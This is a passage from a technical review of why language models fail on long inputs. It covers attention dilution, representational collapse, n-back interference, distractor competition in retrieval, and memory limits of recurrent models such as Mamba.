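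Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The model with scaled attention scores still found the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed on all but short texts. In tests at 8,000 tokens, every attention head in the ordinary model put almost no weight on the digits.

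The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by softmax. Nakanishi changed a position-encoding setting in all the models so they could handle longer texts, without retraining them, and this change hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. Models that switched to scaling after training, or for the last eighth of training, found the number more often than the ordinary model but far less often than the model that used scaling from the start.

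The right rate depends on the model and isn't always the logarithm. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, tested multipliers of the form (ln n)^ξ, where ξ = 1 gives Nakanishi's rule. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, on texts two and four times that length. It predicted the text best with ξ at about 2 to 2.5, although its built-in rule uses 1. They also repeated the experiment that had led Nakanishi to the logarithm, training a 124-million-parameter model that learned a separate multiplier for each length. A ξ of 0.4 to 0.5 best fitted the learned multipliers. Nakanishi's original curve included an added constant and theirs did not, which may account for some of the difference.

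Their theory explains why no single rate works. It counts how many scores lie within each distance t of the highest, calls that number N(t), and finds the largest value of

ln N(t) / t.

A multiplier far below this value doesn't separate the top scores, and one far above it puts all the attention on a single token. Suppose that ten scores, including the winner, lie within 1 of the top and all the rest lie 10 below it. The ten close scores give ln(10)/1, or about 2.3, while the full list gives ln(n)/10, which is only 1.4 even for a million items. The larger value sets the critical multiplier, so it is 2.3 at both 1,000 and 1,000,000 items. If every rival were the same fixed distance below the top, the multiplier would have to grow with ln(n), as in Nakanishi's rule. Hayase and Karakida's estimate of the rate, made from attention scores alone, fell on the same side of 1 as the best-performing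 rate in all eight comparisons. They take the scores as given, so their theory doesn't predict which pattern a new model will learn.

Another approach is top-k attention, which keeps the k highest scores and gives every other token a weight of zero. The highest-scoring token then always gets at least 1/k of the attention, but a relevant token outside the top k gets none. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers with this kind of attention could learn structured-language tasks much faster than those with full attention, and that they did as well or better on new examples. Fixed patterns that don't depend on the content, such as attending only to neighbouring tokens, brought no such benefit. The study is about learning at ordinary lengths, so it doesn't show that top-k attention works on inputs longer than those in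 training.

A different change lets an attention head contribute nothing when nothing in the input is useful to it. Under softmax, such a head must still put its attention somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes results by Qiu and colleagues, who added a gate that can shrink a head's output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. On a long-input benchmark at 128,000 tokens, longer than the model was trained on, the version with the gate scored 58.8 and the version without it 31.7. The gate acts after softmax, so the dilution theorem still applies to the attention weights, and the improvement doesn't show that dilution caused the low score. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce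 the effect on first-token attention in their own models, which had only about a million parameters and may have been too small to show it.

### When two long inputs end in the same numbers

If each token's share of attention shrinks as an input grows, each token can also make less difference to the output. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the network's final representations of the two texts get closer as the text grows, an effect they call representational collapse. Once the representations round to the same numbers, the model must respond to both texts in the same way.

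This harms counting. Suppose a single attention head gives equal weight to a starting token with a value of 0 and to n ones, each with a value of 1. It outputs their average, n/(n + 1). Many language models use bfloat16, a number format that keeps about eight binary digits. For 10 and 11 ones, the outputs are 0.909 and 0.917, which bfloat16 stores as different numbers. For 50 and 51 ones, they are 0.9804 and 0.9808, which both round to 0.98047, so later layers can't recover the count from that number. Without the starting token, the output would be 1 for any number of ones, and the head couldn't count at all.

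A real model has thousands of numbers for each token and many attention heads, so it could record the count elsewhere. The proof rules this out only in the limit, and only if positional information fades to zero with distance. It also covers only inputs that differ by a repeated last token.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it how many ones a sequence contained and comparing its final representations of two sequences that differed by a single one. At a length of only about 50, the difference was close to the limit of the number format's precision. When the sequences contained random digits, the representations stayed distinct at greater lengths but still converged as the sequences grew. Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it faster, which would make the representations indistinguishable at shorter lengths.

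They also tested Gemini 1.5, one of Google's leading models in 2024. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. Its counting errors also grew quickly with length, even with a prompt to work step by step. When adding up a long row of ones, it most often answered 100, which suggests it was estimating the total instead of counting.

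Collapse doesn't explain why the first digit was easier to copy than the last, so Barbero and colleagues look at the routes that information can take through the network. Because each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, information from an early token has many routes to the final position. With five tokens and two layers, information from the first token has five routes and information from the last has only one. They show that a token's influence on the final representation has an upper limit, found by adding up its routes, each weighted by the attention along it. This result relies on simplifying assumptions, including that attention weights don't depend on the input. It shows that early tokens have more opportunity to influence the answer, but not that they always have more influence.

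Barbero and colleagues tried several remedies. On the copying task, Gemini answered more accurately after a hint that the digit might not be a one, and when the string alternated between ones and zeros. A hint could not have brought back a final zero that had vanished completely from the model's internal numbers, so at these lengths the model still had the information and failed to use it. In Gemma 7B, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart, but that result is about the internal numbers and doesn't show that copying improved.

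### Matching a letter from several places back

The n-back task, which psychologists use to test human working memory, can increase load without making the input longer. A person sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter n places earlier. People do worse as n rises, and so do language models, even though a language model has access to the whole sequence.

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) suspected that attention limits how much transformers can hold in working memory. They trained transformers with one layer and one head to identify whether each letter in a sequence matched the letter n places back. Each sequence had 24 letters, with 8 matches and 16 non-matches, and they trained 50 models for each n. As n rose from 1 to 6, accuracy fell and the total entropy of the attention weights increased, even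 though every sequence had the same length. During training, the models became more accurate at a position as they put more attention on the letter n places back. Gong and Zhang concluded that the models failed at high n because they couldn't concentrate enough attention on the target letter.

That evidence is a correlation in a very small network without the layers that normally process each token after attention. Most versions with more layers or more heads scored above 95% at every n tested, although accuracy still dipped slightly as n rose.

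Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, later tested the explanation directly and mostly rejected it. Gong measured success by sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their variability, and is 0 at chance. When Gong replaced the attention weights in trained one-layer models with a fixed split between the current letter and the target, so that no attention went to other letters, sensitivity dropped to about zero. These models had no step after attention that could compare two letters, so the comparison had to happen in the attention weights. The change in attention on the target between matches and non-matches predicted success.

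In the one-layer models, changing softmax to top-k attention or to a version whose weights don't have to sum to 1 reduced the decline with n, but Nakanishi's scaling did not. Adding both a second layer and a connection that carries each token's own numbers forward removed the decline. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can then compare the two.

Gong also examined 15 pretrained models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at n = 2 and in 7 to 8% at n = 3 and 4. Sharpening those heads raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05, while partly erasing the other letters' identities from the model's internal representations raised it by 0.60. The failure is therefore due to interference,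 mostly at the use stage, after selection has succeeded. Erasing the other letters requires knowing the target in advance, so the method can identify the cause but can't serve as a fix.

The models had particular trouble with lures, which are letters that match one at the wrong distance, such as three places back when n is 2. At n = 2 they wrongly accepted a median of 79% of lures that were off by one place, compared with 4% of other non-matches. When they made these errors, their attention usually went to the lure. Even so, a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers detected the wrong distance in 95% of the cases at n = 2. *CogBattery* (2026) found a similar weakness in 54 language models on the 2-back task. These models answered "match" only about 5 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, compared with about 37 points for people. Only three models did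 better than people, and all three were built to reason before answering.

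## An easy question inside a long prompt

A model can answer a question correctly from a single paragraph and then get it wrong when the same paragraph sits inside a long prompt. The added text makes the prompt longer, moves the paragraph to a different place and often introduces statements that the model can mistake for the answer. Researchers disagree about which of these changes causes the errors. If length itself is the cause, even irrelevant text lowers accuracy, and the remedy is a shorter prompt. If competing statements are the cause, removing outdated or contradictory ones matters more than cutting tokens.

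### Where the answer sits

Early work concentrated on position. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions that people had typed into Google, giving them 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each question. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and its place in the list varied. Models usually did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position formed a U. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 88.3% of the time with only the correct passage and 56.1% of the time with no passages, when it had to rely on its training. With 20 or 30 passages and the correct one in the worst position, it did worse than with none.

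Adding passages in this experiment both lengthened the prompt and added distractors. The researchers chose the other passages with a search system that ranked them by relevance to the question, leaving out any that contained the answer. A list of 30 passages therefore had 20 more distractors than a list of 10.

In a second task, which removed most of the meaning from the text, the models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while several other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Performance became nearly perfect when Liu and colleagues put the question before the list as well as after it, so that the models could process each pair after reading which identifier to look for. The same change barely affected results on the Wikipedia questions, where the models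 had to tell a relevant passage from similar ones.

The best and worst positions for a fact vary with the model and the task, so the U shape is not a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the fact was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the fact in the middle than at the start.

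### One hidden sentence and 18 models

The term "context rot" comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, which were current in mid-2025. In most of the tests, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the hidden sentence said the advice was to write every week.

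For each question, Chroma's researchers wrote eight hidden sentences that differed in how closely their embeddings matched the question's. They tested each sentence at eight input lengths and eleven positions. In short inputs, the better models found even the sentences that matched the question least. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and fell faster for the sentences that matched less closely. Position made no notable difference. The question and hidden sentence stayed the same as the input grew, so the researchers concluded that input size was the main cause of the decline.

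The design does not fully support that conclusion. Chroma hid sentences in either essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers, and wrote them to match a common theme of each collection, which for the essays was writing advice. Chroma searched for passages that already answered the question and found none. But a longer sample of essays still contains more passages about writing, so the amount of similar content grew with length. When the sentences hidden in the essays were about an unrelated subject, models found them more easily, but in the research papers the subject made little difference.

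Chroma also added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as one giving a college professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to state that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

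When Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, the models did better than on the original, even though the length and the words were the same. This was the clearest evidence that length alone does not explain the failures. Chroma did not explain why shuffling helped. A coherent essay may draw attention in a way that a jumble of sentences does not, but the study did not measure attention.

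Two further tests are closer to practical use, but they also change more than length. In the first, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, given either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. However, the full histories included passages that only seemed relevant, and the models had to find the relevant ones before they could reason about them. In the second, models copied a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repetitions. Accuracy fell with length, but the models had to write as much as they read, so the test doesn't show whether they failed at reading or at writing.

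### Reciting the evidence and still answering wrongly

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find evidence from its ability to use it. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. They placed the evidence first, in one piece, to make it as easy as possible to find.

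In the simplest of the four tasks, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other tasks came from the standard tests GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programs). For GSM8K, the evidence included worked steps as well as the problem, so it already contained much of the reasoning.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if every character matched. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems correctly, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it. Random guessing would score about 25%. The 30 failed recitations could explain at most 3 points of the 24.2-point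 drop.

"Perfect retrieval" describes only the best cases. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's rate of exact recitation on the addition task fell from 100% to 83%, and Mistral-7B's on MMLU fell from 97.4% to 68.5%. But accuracy also fell at shorter lengths, where recitation held up. With 7,500 tokens of filler, Mistral still recited 98% of the addition problems, while its accuracy on them fell from 68% to 24%.

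The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues tried three more conditions. They replaced the essays with whitespace, then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it but keeping the position numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

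| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Whitespace before the evidence | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

The starting accuracy varied by up to about two points between conditions, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

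The MMLU row fits their conclusion that length alone hurts performance, because the loss was about 20 points whatever the filler contained and wherever it was placed. The addition row fits less well, because essays caused a loss more than four times as large as whitespace placed before the evidence did. On GSM8K, masked filler hurt performance more than visible whitespace did, although it should have hurt less if masking only removed a distraction.

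The recitation test also shows only that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, not that it finds the evidence when answering. Copying is easier in one respect, because each copied word helps the model locate the next. On MMLU, the answering prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the model had to find the evidence and reason about it without writing anything down first. A drop in accuracy there could come from failing to find the evidence or from failing to use it.

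One of their examples does suggest a problem with using the evidence rather than finding it. The evidence stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model found every fact it needed and correctly wrote that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and gave up.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy when the researchers put whitespace between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the numbers perfectly at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU.

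The published figures for Claude are less reliable. The text refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the results table lists Claude 3.5. The table's rows for addition and HumanEval are identical at every length, starting from 90.2%, which suggests a copying error. The row probably belongs to HumanEval, because 90.2% matches 148 correct answers out of its 164 problems, while every other addition score in the paper is a whole percentage. Claude's addition scores are therefore probably unknown. Its accuracy on MMLU is also strange, falling from 82.2% to 14.6%. A model that had only lost track of the evidence should still score about 25% by guessing, so many of Claude's replies probably named no valid option.

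Du and colleagues also proposed a two-prompt remedy. The first prompt asks the model to recite the relevant evidence. The second contains only that recitation and the question, so the model answers without the long text. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on one question-answering test from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, rising from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On another RULER test, it gained nothing at 128,000 tokens.

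The remedy depends on the model reciting the evidence accurately. The researchers left the smaller models out of the RULER results because those models failed to find the evidence and so did worse with the remedy than without it. The improvement also doesn't show whether length or distracting text caused the original failure, because the short second prompt removes both. RULER's distracting text includes documents related to the question.

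### How rivals take attention from the evidence

Softmax gives a reason to expect content to matter more than length. Suppose that an attention head gives the evidence a score of 8 and each of 1,000 other tokens a score of 0. The evidence adds e^8, or about 2,981, to the softmax total, and the other tokens add 1 each. The attention weight on the evidence is then

2,981 / (2,981 + 1,000) = 0.75.

Now add three rivals with a score of 7, treating each as a single token. Each adds e^7, or about 1,097, and the weight on the evidence falls to

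2,981 / (2,981 + 1,000 + 3,290) = 0.41.

About 3,290 more tokens with a score of 0 would do the same damage. Neutral filler still dilutes attention, as the theorem in the previous section implies, but in this example a close rival dilutes it more than a thousand irrelevant tokens do.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this gradual dilution from a second kind of failure, in which a single distractor scores higher than the evidence. Longer text can make this more likely even if most of it is harmless, because each additional irrelevant token is another chance for a high score. If the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve, the highest of N scores is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million.

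In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested these ideas by changing the content of a prompt while keeping its length fixed. (This is not the Liu who led *Lost in the Middle*.) Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", placed at a random depth, and ended by asking for the code. The five models tested had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

For each trial, Liu built one short prompt with only the evidence and the question, and three long prompts. The first used random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as neutral filler. The second used statements in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. The third masked the filler, as Du and colleagues had done.

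Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five models kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at about 2,000. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested at 32,000 tokens with all three kinds of neutral filler, and its accuracy there was still 0.96 to 0.99. In the worked example above, 32,000 filler tokens with a score of 0 would have cut the weight on the evidence to 0.09, and the evidence would have needed a score of about 11.5 to keep a weight of 0.75. Either the attention heads that matter in Qwen2.5-1.5B score the evidence above the filler by roughly that much, or the model can answer with much less attention on the evidence.

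The competing statements cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the median trial at 32,000 tokens, the model gave the right code about 1/117 of the probability it gave in the short prompt, compared with more than 99% when the filler was neutral numbers.

Most of this harm came from statements that gave a different code for the noun in the question. Liu drew the nouns at random, so some prompts had more than one statement about the river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a conflicting statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns made little difference, even though a 512-token prompt held about 40 statements in the same form.

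These results need a different interpretation from the one in the paper's title, because a rival statement makes the question ambiguous. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7306, the prompt doesn't indicate which one the experimenter counts as evidence. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time. At 32,000 tokens, the prompts contained an average of 50 rivals, so the same reader would be right about 2% of the time. The model did better than that, with an accuracy of 11% to 21%.

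The size of the loss doesn't rule out guessing either. With one rival in a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the probability of the right code fell to a geometric mean of about a quarter of its value in the short prompt. A model that picked one of the two codes at random and gave it 93% of the probability would show the same average loss. So Liu's experiment is good evidence that neutral filler does little harm in this task, but it can't show that a model fails to pick out the right statement when the prompt identifies it.

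### Values that keep changing

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as landforms and tools, and asked for the latest value of each. Each value was a word from its category. For example, the landform might change from moraine to plain to valley to dune, with updates to the other 45 categories mixed in, and the correct answer would be dune. The earlier values competed with the correct answer, but the instructions made clear which one counted.

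Wang and Sun increased the number of updates per category from 3 to 400. Each doubling lowered a model's accuracy, the share of final values it reported correctly, by about the same number of percentage points. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models of the time. At 400 updates, nearly all the medium-sized models had fallen to 0%, while the largest still did fairly well.

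Most wrong answers were values that the same category had held earlier. These errors resemble those on the lures in the n-back task, where models accepted a letter that matched at the wrong distance. The model finds the right kind of information but returns an old value instead of the current one, because statements that differ mainly in their order interfere with each other. Of the four stages, the failure lies in selection or use, since the full text remains available.

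With 400 updates for each of 46 categories, the stream contains 18,400 entries, so its length could have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore ran another experiment with the total length fixed and again found that accuracy fell with the logarithm of the number of competing values. Longer values and more categories had similar effects. Telling the model to forget the earlier values or focus on the latest ones helped only marginally.

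The order of the updates changed how the models failed. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of a random mix, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain load and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A test with a handful of updates could therefore make a model look completely reliable even if it would fail with slightly more.

It is unclear how much a larger model helps. Wang and Sun found that models with more parameters resisted interference better, while the size of the context window made no significant difference. But in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models and found that size explained about 6% of the variation in resistance to interference from earlier values. The relationship was not statistically significant.

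### Whether lost attention causes the wrong answer

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received. In each model, Liu picked the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence in the short prompt and tracked them in the long ones. In the short prompt, these heads put 51–77% of their attention on the evidence, depending on the model. With competing statements, the share fell to 17–31%.

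Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the evidence's attention weight explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. That would explain why some dilution can have no visible effect.

But a model that has settled on a rival's code will also attend to the rival, so low attention on the evidence may be a result of the choice, not its cause. In prompts without rivals, where losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. Liu did not change the attention weights and describes the attention findings as predictive, not causal.

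Experiments that do change attention give a partial answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which a passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options. The researchers blocked only the attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy across 21 models fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%, so the models evidently needed that attention to answer well. However, removing a connection is far more drastic than weakening it, so the experiment doesn't show how much attention can be diluted before accuracy drops.

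Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to help models by increasing their attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, on the idea that these tokens carry context forward through a text. They added a fixed bonus to the tokens' attention scores, which raised the attention on them by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B predicted words no better than before. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B appeared to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

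This is weak evidence about long prompts. The experiment covered distances of up to 100 tokens in texts of at most 512, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. The extra attention also went to function words in general, not to the evidence for a particular answer. If a model fails because other text draws attention away from the evidence, giving more attention to tokens such as commas probably would not help.

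Dangal and Shakya's second argument against attention as the cause doesn't work. They gave models four facts about invented people and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention fell off more steeply with distance in the Llama model, so its lower score is what we would expect if lost attention were the cause, though Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. A better argument from the same data is that both models did better as the target moved further away, even though attention falls with distance. But moving the target also changed the spacing of the competing facts, which could account for the improvement.

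Gong's n-back experiments, described earlier, come closer to a test. Sharpening the most important attention heads improved performance only slightly, but the n-back task is far shorter than a document search. A direct test would restore the attention weight on the evidence in a long prompt with competing text, then check whether the model again answered correctly.

### Length in retrieval and in reasoning

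Competing content is the better-supported explanation for retrieval failures. Liu found that neutral filler barely reduced accuracy, and Wang and Sun found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of competing values increased at a fixed length. Someone who asks a model to look up the current price in a long file therefore gains more by deleting old prices than unrelated pages.

The claim that extra length does little harm rests on narrow evidence, however. All of Liu's retrieval results come from one synthetic task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the 32,000-token result comes from a single model. The question also repeated the exact wording of the evidence, which made the evidence as easy as possible to recognize. Chroma found that accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike. A fair extension of Liu's test would keep the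 neutral filler and ask for the river's code in different words.

The effect of length on reasoning is harder to determine, because both conditions that Du and colleagues designed to isolate length also lower accuracy for other reasons. The evidence is clearest for masking. Liu first reproduced its effect on MMLU, where Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then masked the neutral filler in the retrieval task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99 when it could attend to the filler, but only 0.48 to 0.54 when it couldn't. When the filler was numbers, masking it lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy.

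The likely reason is that masking leaves a gap in the position numbers. The model might be able to attend to tokens at positions 1 to 50 and at position 30,051, but to none in between. Training texts contain no such gaps, so a masked prompt is out of distribution as well as long. The harm varied between models and was much smaller for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Whitespace filler can also lower accuracy. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions with and without about 4,000 tokens of filler. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. At half that length, whitespace did not cause such a drop. Long runs of whitespace are presumably rare in training data, so some of the loss that Du and colleagues measured with whitespace may come from its unfamiliarity.

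The study's first experiment used essays as filler. They were ordinary, visible text that seldom resembled an exam question, and with 7,500 tokens of them Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 21.4 points on MMLU. Liu's account of the study overlooks this experiment, describing whitespace as the visible filler and masking as the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect. The essay result is the strongest evidence that added text can harm reasoning without offering a rival answer, but it doesn't prove that length is responsible. Chroma used essays by the same writer and found that they did less harm when their sentences were shuffled.

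Both studies can be right about what they measured. Looking up a code requires matching the question to one statement, while answering an exam question requires combining several parts of the evidence, so small disturbances may matter more there. GPT-4o lost only one point on MMLU with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, which suggests that the effect is much weaker in some larger models. The missing experiment would give models of several sizes reasoning problems with 30,000 tokens of visible, dull text, and compare their immediate answers with those they give after writing out their steps.

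## A fixed-size memory given too many facts

The transformers in the previous section could still attend to the whole prompt when they answered. For every token, each attention layer stores a value, which holds content, and a key, which later tokens use to find that content. This record, the key–value cache, grows with the input. A recurrent language model instead keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called the recurrent state, which it updates as it reads each token and uses to answer. If the state no longer holds a fact when the question arrives, the model can't go back to the text for it.

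Developers accept this limit because recurrent models need less computation on long inputs. Their computation per token stays constant, while a transformer's grows with the number of earlier tokens. Mamba and RWKV are the best-known recurrent families.

### Writing to the state and reading from it

Each layer of Mamba-2, the second version of Mamba, has several heads with separate states. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write a head's update and read-out as

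h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t.

(A different Chen led the study of film reviews.) h_t is the state after token t, x_t is the content to store, and B_t is the key that determines where in the state x_t goes. The multiplier α_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state is kept. C_t is the query that reads from the state, and y_t is the result. The original Mamba uses the same two steps but arranges the numbers differently.

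Suppose the state holds only two numbers and α is always 1, so nothing fades. The first fact has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value 20. The state is then (10, 20), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 10. A third fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 30 adds (18, 24), which makes the state (28, 44). The query (1, 0) now returns 28 instead of 10, because the third key overlaps with the first.

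In general, a query that matches the key of token s returns

y_t = α_(s:t) (C_t · B_s) x_s + Σ_(i≠s) α_(i:t) (C_t · B_i) x_i,

where α_(i:t) is the share of token i's content that has survived until token t. The first term is the content the model wants, and the second is interference from everything else in the state. Interference is zero only if the keys are all at right angles to each other. Mamba-2's keys have 128 numbers, so a head has room for at most 128 such keys. If the keys instead point in random directions, the interference from 128 other values of similar size is about as large as the value itself. Later layers can tolerate some of this error, and a model has many heads, so these figures don't set a firm limit on the number of facts.

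### How much a fixed number of bits can hold

A firm limit does follow from counting. A state of S numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(Sb) different forms. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n different texts of length n. Once n exceeds

Sb / log₂ V,

there are more texts than states, so at least two texts must leave the model in the same state, and it can't tell them apart. The argument covers any fixed-size summary, including a text compressed into one vector.

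This limit is very high for real models. The Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters has a state of 12.9 million numbers. At 16 bits per number and with a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 13 million tokens of arbitrary text. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so in principle more of it would fit.

A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the input. Chen and colleagues calculate that the state of one Mamba-2 layer is as large as a transformer layer's cache for 128 tokens. Mamba-2 models usually have about twice as many layers as comparable transformers, so the transformer's whole cache is larger than the whole Mamba-2 state once the input exceeds roughly 256 tokens.

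### Falcon-Mamba with 15 to 160 facts

Recurrent models fail long before they reach the counting limit. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B, a Mamba model with seven billion parameters, lists of 15 to 160 facts. Each fact paired three random letters, such as "zqc", with a five-digit number, and the model had to return the number for a given set of letters. Evenly spaced padding between the facts kept every prompt at 1,200 tokens, and no two facts contradicted each other.

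At the lightest loads, the model recalled slightly more than 80% of the facts. Accuracy dropped as the researchers added facts, and at the heaviest loads the model recalled only a few of them. The researchers asked for each fact separately, so the drop means the model became more likely to get any given fact wrong. Prompt length stayed constant, so it did not cause the drop.

Lack of raw space is also an unlikely cause. Three random letters and five random digits carry about 31 bits, so 160 facts carry fewer than 5,000. Ben-Kish and colleagues give the model's state as 4,096 channels of 16 numbers, which at 16 bits per number is more than a million bits. Even if that were the whole state, the facts would need less than 0.5% of it. More likely, the update and read-out rules use the space inefficiently. Interference may also grow faster than the number of facts, because a longer list of three-letter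 keys contains more keys that resemble each other.

A wrong answer in this experiment could mean either that the state had lost the number or that the query failed to retrieve it. Training a separate classifier to recover the numbers from the state would help distinguish the two.

Falcon-Mamba had no special training for this task, which may explain why it missed almost a fifth of the facts even when given only a few. Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore also trained two-layer Mamba models from scratch on recall alone. The prompts had 384 tokens and up to 128 facts. Each key and each value took one token. The smallest model had 64 channels with one number each, and the largest had 512 channels with 16 numbers each.

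Accuracy fell with load in these models too. Models with larger states recalled more facts, but most couldn't retrieve all 128, even though they had trained on lists of that length. Adding channels and adding numbers per channel both helped, and models used space best with about 32 times as many channels as numbers per channel. These results show that state size affects recall, which the Falcon-Mamba test alone could not show.

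### Reading the text in separate pieces

Ben-Kish and colleagues then avoided the overload by giving the model less to store at a time. Their method cuts a long text into chunks of equal length and adds the question to each. The model processes each chunk separately, starting from an empty state. The method keeps the chunk that gives the most certain prediction for the first token of the answer, and the model answers from that chunk alone. For most of the models, the prompt also includes an instruction to reply "Error" if a passage doesn't contain the answer, so the method can discard those chunks.

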